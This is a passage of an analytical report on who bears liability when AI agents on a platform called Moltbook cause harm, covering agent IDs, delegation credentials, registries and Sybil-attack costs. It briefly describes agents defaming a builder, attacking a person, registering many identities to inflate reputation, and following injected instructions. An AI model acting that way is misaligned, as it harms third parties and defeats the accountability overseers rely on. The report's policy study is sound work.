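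Shared errors do not always lead to herding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes an experiment by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a task that had been used to test whether finance professionals follow the crowd. The models relied on their own information 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. Models told to maximize profit did begin to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, though not readily.

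When agents move a price together, competition law may not help, because it generally requires an agreement. Reed and colleagues point out that agents built on similar models can converge without one. They go too far when they claim that correlated behavior among humans is always intentional, since a bank run can happen without anyone planning it.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Philosophers discussed harm with many contributors long before AI agents existed. Thompson (1980) described a "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argued that assigning responsibility to whoever ranks highest, or to the group as a whole, distorts it. He recommended asking what each person caused and whether they acted willingly, and then examining their excuses.

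In the seed shop's case, this rules out blaming Meta just because it owns Moltbook, or blaming all operators collectively. But if the 10,000 operators are judged individually, each can say, "My agent fetched one public page, and I had no idea the others would too." Unlike officials, the operators are strangers to one another, with no shared employer that can keep records and discipline them.

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn create a further problem. The argument runs as follows:

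1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, and the manufacturer answers if it does something else.
3. A learning machine changes its behavior through contact with its surroundings, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
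4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm done by machines that learn. In one example, an elevator that learns from traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting.

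The claim about prediction is the easiest to attack. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer can predict a learning machine's errors statistically, but says this can't guarantee that a particular error won't happen. Negligence, however, depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the particular error, and a platform that sends thousands of agents to the same links can foresee that some small site will crash.

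Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* (2024) rejects the claim about control, using the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to just walk away. The driver owes the family an explanation and an assurance of having taken care. In Kiener's view, people are answerable in this sense whenever they cause a harm they had a duty to guard against, however small their contribution. Adding more contributors excuses nobody, so AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few.

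This seems right about what people owe each other morally, if running an agent carries a duty to avoid overloading websites. But Kiener is concerned with explanations, not compensation, and apologies would not replace the shop's lost sales.

The law also has trouble with causation here. Under the common test, an act is a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. The site would have crashed even if any one agent had been absent, so none of the 10,000 operators counts as a cause. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* avoids this result by counting an act as a cause if it was part of a set of acts sufficient to do the harm, but it excuses anyone whose contribution was trivial, even if they were careless. An operator whose agent fetched one page would almost certainly be excused.

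### A gap in blame or a gap in evidence

Many apparent responsibility gaps are probably gaps in evidence. The shop's server logs show where the requests came from, Moltbook may know which agents retrieved the post, and the agents' instructions are on their operators' machines. Together, these records might show that Moltbook had told every agent to wake on the hour, or that one badly configured agent had sent half the requests. The shop would then have an ordinary negligence claim. But the shop has only its own logs and needs a court's help to get the other records.

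If complete records showed that everyone had taken reasonable care, more evidence would not identify anyone to blame. This gap in blame isn't unique to AI. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who loses a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. But one small shop bears the herd's cost unless the law shifts it. The gap should narrow with experience, because a platform that has seen one herd crash a website can no longer claim that the next one was unexpected.

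### Who could bear the seed shop's loss

The table applies the main proposals to the shop's $20,000 loss.

| Approach | Who would pay | Cost to an operator with one harmless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest avoider | Probably Moltbook | Nothing directly, but perhaps slower visits or a small fee |
| Market share, counted by agent | All 10,000 operators | $2, plus the trouble of answering the claim |
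| Market share, counted by model | Model developers | Slightly higher prices for using a model |
| Operational agency | Whoever made careless design choices, or nobody | No damages, but perhaps a demand for files and logs |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers, if operators are liable | A yearly premium |
| Compensation fund | Everyone who pays into it | A few dollars a year |

The cheapest-avoider argument, which also applied to the leaked customer file, is associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. His book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) argues that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. An individual operator could not see that many agents were about to visit the shop's site at once. The shop could have paid for protection against surges, but then every small website would have to do the same. Moltbook can see a link becoming popular, and its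 instruction file influences when agents visit. Moltbook could spread out their visits or give them a stored copy of the page.

Spreading out agents' activity over time prevents herding only up to a point. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated a market in which 400 agents reacting to one headline almost always caused a crash. When each agent traded on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, crashes fell to 13 percent of runs, but 600 agents trading this way still caused a crash in 97 percent. Moltbook therefore seems the best party to bear the loss, though it could not prevent every herd. Courts would normally also require proof that Moltbook had been careless.

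Market-share liability comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). A woman blamed her cancer on a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not show which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court allowed her to seek damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. If the seed shop sued operators on this basis, it would spend far more than $2 finding each one. Suing model developers would be more practical, and a developer whose models ran 40 percent of the agents would owe $8,000. But the drug companies had all sold the same allegedly dangerous product, while a model that fetches a recommended web page is working properly.

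*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes inferring human fault from how an AI system works. A court would treat the system's goals as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what people could have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of care. The court would then draw a graph of the people, companies and agents involved, and judge how much each link between them mattered.

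Mukherjee and Chang apply this method to RealPage, whose software recommended rents to competing landlords. The US government alleges that RealPage used the landlords' confidential data to replace competition with coordination. Under Mukherjee and Chang's approach, the software's design helps show an unlawful agreement even if the landlords never met. In related private suits, 27 landlords have agreed to pay a total of $141.8 million to settle.

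In the seed shop's case, the connection between Moltbook and the agents would matter a great deal if Moltbook had told them all to follow popular links and had ignored earlier surges. The connection between one operator and one agent would hardly matter. Mukherjee and Chang would find nobody at fault for an unforeseeable result, so their method can make up for missing evidence but can't assign blame when nobody is at fault. It might also find fault too easily, because it would treat developers as knowing about risks that appear in a model's training data, and almost every risk appears in a large language model's training data.

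Compulsory insurance works for cars because drivers are often liable for accidents. Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so it would not help the shop unless the law also made operators liable without fault. Insurers would struggle to set a premium, since nobody has reliable figures on losses, and issuing a policy for one hobbyist's agent might cost more than the losses it would be expected to cover.

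A compensation fund could pay the shop without finding anyone at fault. If herds caused $1 million in losses a year and operators split the cost equally across Moltbook's roughly 185,000 active agents, they would pay about $5.40 per agent, plus administrative costs. A fund seems the fairest way to cover losses that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. For other losses, it would be a poor substitute for liability, because a flat charge gives Moltbook no reason to spread out visits and costs a careful operator as much as a reckless one. Charging reckless operators more would require a reliable record of what each agent did and who runs each one.

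## Identifying an agent and the person behind it

Charging reckless operators more, like suing them, depends on linking an agent's act to a person or firm. Moltbook labels some agents "human-verified", which suggests that it has made this link. But people use the word "verification" for answers to three different questions:

1. Does an agent run this account, or a person posing as one?
2. Which agent is it?
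3. Who answers for what it does?

A site may know that software wrote a post without knowing whose software it was. A company may take responsibility for an account whether a program or an employee writes the posts. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that assigning liability, keeping out attackers and giving agents better service may require very different information. Some purposes may not require identifying the agent at all.

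### What Moltbook's own checks establish

The claim post shows only that whoever controls an X account also had the agent's claim link. It does not show that a person posted the message, because programs can also post on X, or that an agent runs the Moltbook account, because someone could send the registration command by hand. Still, X may hold a phone number or email address for the account, which would give an investigator a lead.

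By June 2026, the number of agents labeled "human-verified" was slightly higher than the number researchers had ever seen write anything, so most of the agents that post may have an X account behind them.

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that people can solve and programs supposedly cannot. Moltbook requires a reverse CAPTCHA for new posts, which tests for reading at machine speed. A person can still pass it with a short script that sends the puzzle to a language model. Passing therefore shows that a model was available when somebody posted, not that the model wrote the post. A harder puzzle would not fix this, because the person could use a better model.

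An agent's access token comes closer to showing which agent is posting, since Moltbook can tell whether two posts used the same token. But the operator may have changed the agent's model, personality and memory between those posts, and anyone who copied the token from the open database could have used it too.

### Agent IDs

The EU's AI Act generally requires providers to let people know that they are dealing with an AI system, but not which one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of a system, meaning roughly one running copy with its own user and history. People could use the ID to look up that instance's history, much as they can use a tail number to look up the history of a particular plane. Copies of the same model need separate IDs because they can behave very differently, depending on their instructions and on whether an attacker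 has hijacked them.

An ID contains an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier has one part for the system and another for the instance. The suggested attributes are a system card, which describes the system and its test results; a database of past incidents; and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. The list does not include the user's name, which Chan and colleagues think may belong in an ID only in high-stakes settings, where perhaps only authorities should see it.

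The deployer, the company that runs the system for its users, issues the ID and sends it with each request the agent makes to another service. The service then has to rule out three kinds of fraud:

- Someone may alter the ID on its way. An encrypted connection prevents this.
- Someone may invent an ID and attribute it to a respected company. The company's digital signature exposes the forgery.
- Someone may attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Preventing this requires a cryptographic link between the ID and the particular message.

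Even a genuine ID can contain mistakes, so the service also has to trust the company that issued it.

If an agent misbehaves, a service can block its ID and notify the deployer, which can shut the agent down. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, describe revocable certificates that vouch for particular properties of an agent, such as which tools it can use. They don't specify when the issuer should revoke a certificate, but note that claims about an agent's behavior may become outdated the longer it runs. This is a serious problem for OpenClaw agents, which add to their own memory and may rewrite their own personality files, so a certificate issued in January may describe the same agent poorly by March.

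It is also hard to say who should issue an OpenClaw agent's ID, because the agent runs on its operator's computer and may use models from several companies. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh used several companies' models. Each company could have issued an ID for its own part of that agent's work, but none could have vouched for the whole agent.

### Delegation credentials

An agent ID need not show that anyone authorized the agent to act. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, add this with a credential built on OAuth and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google". It uses three digital records, called tokens:

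- The user's ID token comes from an identity provider, such as Google, and contains information about the human user.
- The agent's ID token describes the agent, including its identifier and perhaps its abilities and limits. The user first registers the agent with the identity provider, or the company supplying the agent does so automatically.
- The delegation token authorizes the agent to act for the user. The user signs it, and it refers to the other two tokens. It should also contain an expiry date or an address where a service can check whether the user has revoked it.

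A service checks that all three match before it lets the agent in. The result is only as reliable as the identity provider's own checks, because the user's identity may be only an email account.

The delegation token can also limit what the agent may do. South and colleagues recommend writing the limits as precise rules about files, websites and other resources, because a model may misread an instruction in plain English or an attacker may persuade it to ignore one. Even a tricked agent then cannot open a forbidden folder, provided somebody enforces the rules. In the shop example, the customer file was on the owner's own machine and the stranger's server accepted it, so a credential that only outside services check would not have stopped the leak.

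The table compares the checks.

| Check | Does an agent run the account? | Which agent? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim post | Not shown | Not shown | Leads to an X account |
| Reverse CAPTCHA | Weak evidence | Not shown | Not shown |
| Moltbook access token | Not shown | Shows which account, unless someone has stolen the token | Not shown |
| Agent ID | Yes, if the issuer is reliable | Yes | Only if the record links to a person or firm |
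| Delegation credential | Yes, if the registration is reliable | Yes | Yes, as far as the identity provider has checked |

### A chain from operator to sub-agent

Suppose the operator of the "fearless consumer champion" agent uses both systems. The operator logs in to an identity provider that has checked their passport, registers the agent, and signs a token that lets it read public reviews and post on Moltbook until 31 December. The agent then creates a sub-agent to do the posting. The sub-agent has its own ID, which links to the main agent's, and may post only in one Moltbook community, and only for seven days. On the third day, the sub-agent falsely accuses the builder of cheating customers.

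If each party sees only what it needs, they could learn the following.

| Party | What it can learn | What it cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | That an agent wrote the post, the sub-agent's identifier, and who issued it | The operator's name, and which agent created the sub-agent |
| Moltbook | All of that, plus the main agent's identifier, both sets of permissions, and a pseudonym for the operator | The operator's name and private instructions |
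| A court | The operator's name from the identity provider, and the instructions and logs from the operator | Anything nobody recorded, perhaps including what prompted the accusation |

The builder can name the exact agent in a complaint, and Moltbook can suspend either the sub-agent or everything the main agent has created. The court can see that the operator authorized public posting, which could help show that the operator was a publisher under English law. But the operator may have allowed posting without telling the agent to defame anyone, so the court would still need to see the agent's instructions to judge how careful the operator was. If the sub-agent had posted on the ninth day, its permission would have expired, and Moltbook would have to explain why it accepted the post.

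The chain breaks if the sub-agent runs on a service that does not issue IDs. Chan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an agent creates sub-agents with several companies to make scam phone calls. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID, and the police follow the links back to the user. They concede that the police could probably find the user through internet addresses anyway, so the IDs may mainly make the search faster.

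### Standards and industry schemes in late 2026

Engineers can already give software an identity inside a single company. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the technology, explains that standards groups mostly treat agents as "workloads", or running programs, rather than as users. An agent has no face or fingerprint and may exist only briefly, so identity systems check the program and tie it cryptographically to a person or organization. Under the SPIFFE standard, for example, each program receives a digital certificate. This approach works best where one organization controls both the agents and the systems they enter.

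The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started with companies too. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, could work for agents. They asked how to link an agent's identity to a human's and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. But they left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first effort, which excludes most of the agents on Moltbook. According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, NIST received over 600 formal responses and was still planning the demonstration in November. NIST staff also published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October (Booth, 2026).

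The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, also discussed the problem at its November meeting. Flanagan reports that existing standards have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. It is also still unclear what a service needs to know when an agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that existing protocols and products leave a gap in legal attribution. This seems right for Moltbook, because a program can prove that it holds a valid key even if no court can find the person who gave it the key.

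Companies are building their own schemes. Nvidia's combines controls on a running agent with optional hardware monitoring, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes work on verifiable trust and human approval at three organizations: GLEIF, which oversees identity codes for companies; the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards; and iProov, a face verification company. *AICID* (2026), a prototype for scientific publishing, gives each AI contributor a public record that must name a linked human operator.

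No common system for identifying agents has emerged. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, said in August that US federal agencies had no unified way to establish an agent's identity.

### Senator Warner's registry

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. The bill would create a registry of trusted AI agents at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to his office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the registry as a list of software providers that people could use to establish human ownership of an agent.

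The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Warner released in June, is mainly meant to make large platforms admit agents that act for their users. It would do less to identify operators than these descriptions suggest. An agent provider would have to register with the FTC before its agents could use a platform's special interface. The FTC could let the provider vouch for itself at first, and then the FTC or an approved certification body would evaluate the registration within 180 days. The FTC could remove providers that broke the rules, and platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers.

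The registry would therefore list providers, so a customer of a commercial agent service would not appear in it. But the draft also counts people who run agents for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist with an OpenClaw agent would have to register personally to use the interface.

The bill would require agents to keep real-time records of their actions for their users' benefit. A user could ask to see the records or have them deleted, but the builder would have no right to them. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not say who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorization.

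The draft also directs NIST to find or develop standards for delegation that users can limit and revoke, for checking an agent's identity and registration, and for auditable records. These standards could help victims more than the registry, because smaller platforms could adopt them too.

It is unclear whether the draft would cover Moltbook. It applies to a service "provided by an online platform" with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in a month. Moltbook is far too small if that threshold applies to the service itself, but Meta's ownership might bring it under the law if the threshold applies to the platform that provides it.

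Self-certification also has a poor record. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. To avoid this, the draft excludes certification bodies that depend on a single provider or platform for most of their revenue. But a body that many providers pay would still have a reason to please them.

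### Whether IDs should be compulsory

The best argument for compulsory IDs is the comparison with license plates, which Chan and colleagues also make. A plate lets the authorities find a car's owner after an accident without showing the driver's name to everyone on the street. Operators who know a victim can find them have more reason to be careful. A voluntary scheme would miss the operators who most want to avoid being found.

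A law requiring operators to identify themselves publicly would face a serious objection, because it would restrict anonymous speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. An employee might use an agent to publish evidence of safety violations in order to hide their identity. The objection is much weaker against a label showing only that an agent runs the account. It also applies mainly to government rules, since the First Amendment does not stop a private company such as Meta from setting identity rules for its own site.

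Surveillance is a problem even if no name is public. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight to a job interview, mentioning a medical condition the flight must suit and that their employer must not find out. These instructions reveal far more than a list of websites visited. An ID that stays the same everywhere would let companies combine such details. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider could track an agent across every service it enters. An attacker could also use leaked activity records to choose which agents to target.

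One remedy is to give an agent a different pseudonym on each service. But one of the main reasons for having IDs is to let services see that an agent causing trouble on one site has already caused trouble on another, and separate pseudonyms would prevent that. A trusted intermediary could link the pseudonyms when investigating an incident, but it would have to hold very sensitive records.

Agents on private machines are harder to identify. Someone who runs an openly released model at home does not need a deployer, so no company can refuse to run the agent if it lacks an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest a service like Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates to websites. Such a service would make it easy for home users to get an ID, but Let's Encrypt checks only that someone controls a web address, not who they are.

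The platform would therefore have to refuse agents without IDs. This would be hard for an ordinary website, because an agent could pose as a human visitor. It would be much easier for Moltbook, whose rules let only agents write. Moltbook could require an ID from every account without first working out which ones are agents. A person posing as an agent would also need an ID, and would be just as easy to trace.

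Stolen and rented credentials weaken even a universal rule. In Moltbook's first week, a stranger with a copied token would have looked exactly like the real agent. Chan and colleagues warn that relying too much on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the means to defend themselves, and say that an ID should probably not be the only evidence. A court could question the registered operator first and let them show that someone else had used the credential.

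*Binding Agent ID* (2025) offers a stronger technical defense. Its prototype checks the operator's biometrics and produces cryptographic proof of which code the agent ran, so a thief could not simply use a copied key with another program. This would not stop someone from renting out their identity, because they could pass the biometric check themselves. It also would not stop prompt injection, in which the right person's agent runs the right code but follows a stranger's instructions.

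Surveillance and theft seem to be the strongest objections to a universal ID requirement, and are good reasons to limit it to activities where an agent can do serious damage. Chan and colleagues suggest large financial transactions and contact with people as candidates. They recommend limited experiments and would still let agents without IDs use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

### Identity in escrow

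A middle course is to verify operators but keep their names from the platform and the public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary hold the operator's identity and reveal it when needed, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation. The operator would prove their identity to the intermediary once and receive a pseudonymous credential for Moltbook. If the agent defamed the builder, a court could order the intermediary to disclose the operator's name.

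Escrow would reveal more than a personhood credential, which shows only that some real person stands behind an account. It would also let the builder identify an anonymous poster with only one court order. At present, the builder could sue an unknown "John Doe" in a US court and ask for an order against Moltbook, which might supply an email address and an X account. X might then supply an IP address, and an internet provider might know which customer was using it at the time. The search fails if the operator used a throwaway email address and hid their connection, or if a company has already deleted its records.

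Courts do not automatically order the disclosure of an anonymous user's identity. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous poster, identify the exact statements at issue, and produce enough evidence to support the claim. The court would then weigh the strength of the case and the need for the name against the right to speak anonymously. Delaware's Supreme Court set a similar test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), but some other US courts require less.

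In England, a victim can seek a Norwich Pharmacal order, named after a 1974 case. It requires someone who was involved in another person's wrongdoing, even innocently, to identify the wrongdoer. The victim must show an arguable wrong and a need for the information, and the court considers whether disclosure would be proportionate.

These tests need some adjustment for agents. Under *Dendrite*, the plaintiff should post a notice on the message board where the statement appeared. On Moltbook, only the agent might read the notice, and it might never tell its operator. An intermediary could contact the operator directly.

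The evidence requirement is also awkward for the builder, who can show that the accusation is false but has never seen the instructions that determine whether the operator was careless. *Cahill* dealt with a similar difficulty by not requiring a public figure to prove, at this stage, what an anonymous author knew. A court could treat an operator's carelessness the same way. Before deciding whether to release the operator's name, it could also let the operator respond through a lawyer and submit the agent's instructions. An operator who had forbidden the agent to make claims about real people might then defeat a weak case without losing their anonymity.

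Escrow would make it easier to identify people for abusive reasons as well as legitimate ones. Critics now have some protection from companies that only want to intimidate them, because tracing someone is difficult. If it stops being difficult, critics would have to rely on the legal test for that protection, so the intermediary should not release names just because Moltbook or an angry reader asks.

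The intermediary would also hold a list of names that hackers and governments might want. Two organizations could each hold part of the information needed to identify an operator, so that neither could identify one alone. Moltbook would be a poor choice for either role, given its open database. Meta might protect the names better, but it could also link them to what it knows about those people from Facebook and Instagram.

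## Counting people instead of accounts: resistance to Sybil attacks

A verified identity can show who stands behind an account, but not how many other accounts the same person has. In Moltbook's open database, Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 owners, an average of about 88 agents per owner.

The average is a poor guide to the typical owner. One person with a script could have registered hundreds of thousands of agents, and some agents may never have had an owner, because registration comes before the claim post. The 17,000 may also count people with several X accounts more than once. The Institute for Security and Technology still sees the ratio as a sign of heavy centralization, which seems right.

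An ordinary forum would look for bots and remove them, but Moltbook can't, because every account is supposed to be a bot. A hundred agents run by one dishonest operator may look just like a hundred agents run by a hundred honest operators, so the platform has to count operators.

In a Sybil attack, one party opens many accounts and poses as separate users. On Moltbook, this could push a scam up the feed, make a false accusation look widely accepted, or let a banned operator return. The operator may not intend the attack. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes an agent that chooses to register many identities to improve its reputation.

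### Douceur's result

The attack got its name from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which also proved how hard it is to prevent. Douceur imagined computers that know one another only through messages. Each participant is supposed to present one identity, but dishonest ones may present several. Without a trusted authority, participants have to test newcomers themselves or let existing members vouch for them.

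A test has to be a task that one party could not do for two accounts at once, such as a puzzle that keeps a computer busy for a minute. But someone with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as 1,000 participants. All accounts also have to be tested at the same time. Otherwise one ordinary computer can solve a puzzle, register an account, and repeat without limit.

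Letting members vouch for newcomers makes Sybil attacks harder to prevent. If any ten members can admit a newcomer, an attacker who gets ten accounts can admit as many more as they like. If members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can pass the tests one by one under different names. With 1,000 honest members and a requirement that ten members vouch for each newcomer, the attacker could approach 100 separate groups of ten, using a different name with each.

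To resist Sybil attacks without an authority, a system would need participants with nearly equal resources, simultaneous tests of every identity, and more participants vouching for each newcomer than there are dishonest participants. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. Moltbook's reverse CAPTCHA doesn't meet them, since an attacker can solve the puzzles one after another with as many language model calls as they can afford.

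Moltbook is a central authority, so Douceur's result does not rule out a solution there. But an authority helps only if it can tell people apart, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offered no method for ensuring this. Moltbook relies on X for this, through the claim post. Douceur warned that systems relying on another body's checks can lose their protection when that body makes changes for unrelated reasons. If X made it easier to open accounts, Moltbook would become easier to attack.

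### Why free names defeat punishment

An operator can escape punishment with only one account at a time if replacing it is free. In *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick studied a game in which players repeatedly meet at random and can change their names. A player who cheats can shed a bad reputation by taking a new name.

Cooperation can survive if players treat newcomers badly until they prove themselves, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. Honest newcomers suffer too, but Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium sustains significantly more cooperation. According to *Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of seminar slides on their work, trusting newcomers instead rewards people who misbehave and change names, while banning anonymity would make some communities unworkable.

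On Moltbook, the dues might be a 30-day period in which a new agent's votes do not count. That would inconvenience a banned operator who needs a replacement agent immediately. But the game only models players who change names, and a Sybil attacker holds thousands of names at once. A program can wait out 10,000 probation periods as easily as one, so the delay would do little to stop a patient attacker.

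### The price of a fifth of the votes

Suppose each account has one vote and an attacker adds *a* accounts to *n* honest ones. The attacker's share of the votes is *s* = *a*/(*a* + *n*), so the attacker needs *a* = *sn*/(1 − *s*) accounts to hold a share *s*.

Moltbook listed 206,839 human-verified agents in June 2026. If all of them were honest and each had one vote, an attacker would need to add 51,710 accounts to hold 20 percent of the votes. If each owner had one vote and there were 17,000 honest owners, the attacker would need to pose as 4,250 owners to hold the same share.

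| Cost of one identity | One vote per account (51,710 needed) | One vote per owner (4,250 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $517 | $43 |
| $1 | $51,710 | $4,250 |
| $10 | $517,100 | $42,500 |
| $100 | $5,171,000 | $425,000 |

If an extra owner costs the same to fake as an extra account, counting owners makes the attack cheaper, because there are fewer honest votes to outnumber. Counting owners helps only if posing as an extra owner costs at least 12 times as much as opening an extra account. That is plausible if an account costs a cent and using a real person's identity costs $10. The attack would then cost $42,500 instead of $517. But if an "owner" is only a throwaway X account, the change could do more harm than good.

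Most attackers also don't need a fifth of the whole site. Li found that posts on Moltbook's suggested topics drew 38 upvotes on average. To supply half the votes on such a post, an attacker needs 38 accounts, which would cost 38 cents at a cent each or $380 at $10 each. One vote per owner can therefore make dominating the site expensive, but promoting a single profitable scam would remain affordable.

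### Fees, deposits and phone numbers

A fee is the simplest way to raise the price of an identity. At $10 per account, the attack on the whole site would cost over half a million dollars. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) object that fees burden people with low incomes most and do not stop the most profitable abuse. A scammer who expects to steal $1,000 through each account will still pay the $10.

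A refundable deposit costs honest operators less, but it also costs less for attackers who avoid detection. An attacker who deposits $517,100 for a month and gets it all back loses only the interest, about $2,150 at 5 percent a year. Deposits therefore depend on the platform's ability to catch attackers and on a fair procedure for deciding who forfeits the money.

Phone and social-account checks take an honest operator a few minutes and require giving up some privacy, but attackers can use virtual phone numbers or buy accounts in bulk. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year in 2022. Checking a photograph of an identity document is more intrusive, and it is no longer reliable because AI can produce a convincing picture of a person holding a fake license.

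### Looking for accounts that belong together

A platform can also let accounts in freely, then search for groups of accounts that seem to share an owner. The best evidence comes from ERC-8004, a public registry of AI agents that opened on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and spread to BNB Smart Chain and Base. Anyone can register an agent there, and anyone except its owner or authorized operator can rate it.

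Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined over 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings up to 13 May in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* On Ethereum, fewer than 3 percent of registration transactions created nearly half the agents, because one transaction could register up to 182. Very few of the registered agents worked. Among agents rated on a scale of 0 to 100, the typical one needed only one more top rating to reach an average of 90. Submitting a rating cost between 0.27 and 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. Owners could get around the ban on rating their own agents by opening a new wallet.

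To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base because their wallets shared a source of funds. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 86.8 percent of rated agents on Base would have no ratings left.

These percentages may include reviewers who are not attackers, because a shared source of funds can link strangers, for example if they withdrew money from the same exchange. BNB Smart Chain also had only 76 reviewers. But the largest groups moved from agent to agent giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each person or firm rather than each address.

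This kind of analysis burdens honest users only when it flags them by mistake. Mistakes seem especially likely on Moltbook, where unrelated agents run on the same models, follow the same instruction file and may wake at the same times. An attacker who knows what the platform looks for can also pay for each account separately and vary the accounts' schedules. Link analysis is probably more useful for choosing which accounts to investigate than for deciding which to ban.

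### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a token that proves its holder is a distinct human being without revealing which one. Adler and colleagues require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to trace or link what the person does with it, even if the issuer and the websites work together.

In practice, an operator would use a credential like this:

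1. The operator enrolls with an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that they are a real person who does not already have one of its credentials.
2. The operator's device gives Moltbook a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that the credential is valid without showing it.
3. Moltbook receives a pseudonym that works only on Moltbook. If the operator returns with the same credential, Moltbook gets the same pseudonym. Another site would get a different one.
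4. The operator renews the credential from time to time, which limits the use of stolen or sold ones.

Moltbook could let each pseudonym run several agents but give those agents a single shared vote. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site might, for example, allow three accounts per person, since any fixed limit prevents one person from posing as thousands.

The limit applies to each issuer separately. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single government or company can decide who may take part online. But a person who enrolls with five issuers could pose as five people. Under the earlier assumptions, an attacker would then need 850 people instead of 4,250. A dishonest issuer could do much more damage by creating credentials for people who do not exist.

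Credentials can also exclude honest people. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures Adler and colleagues cite, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Some operators are companies, but the credential is for human beings. Moltbook would have to either require a credential from an employee or count companies separately, which an attacker could exploit by setting up shell companies.

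*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) objects that proof of personhood does not work for AI agents, because an agent has no body and anyone can copy it easily. It suggests looking for a form of uniqueness suited to agents, perhaps based on a fingerprint of the model, a statement from the operator, or a deposit. Such uniqueness would matter if agents voted in their own right, but to decide who is responsible, it is enough to know whether two agents have the same operator.

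### World ID and agents

The best-known attempt to build such a system is World ID, from World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded as Worldcoin. A device called the Orb scans a person's eyes, and the person receives a unique identifier on their phone. World attracted users partly by offering cryptocurrency for scans (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*).

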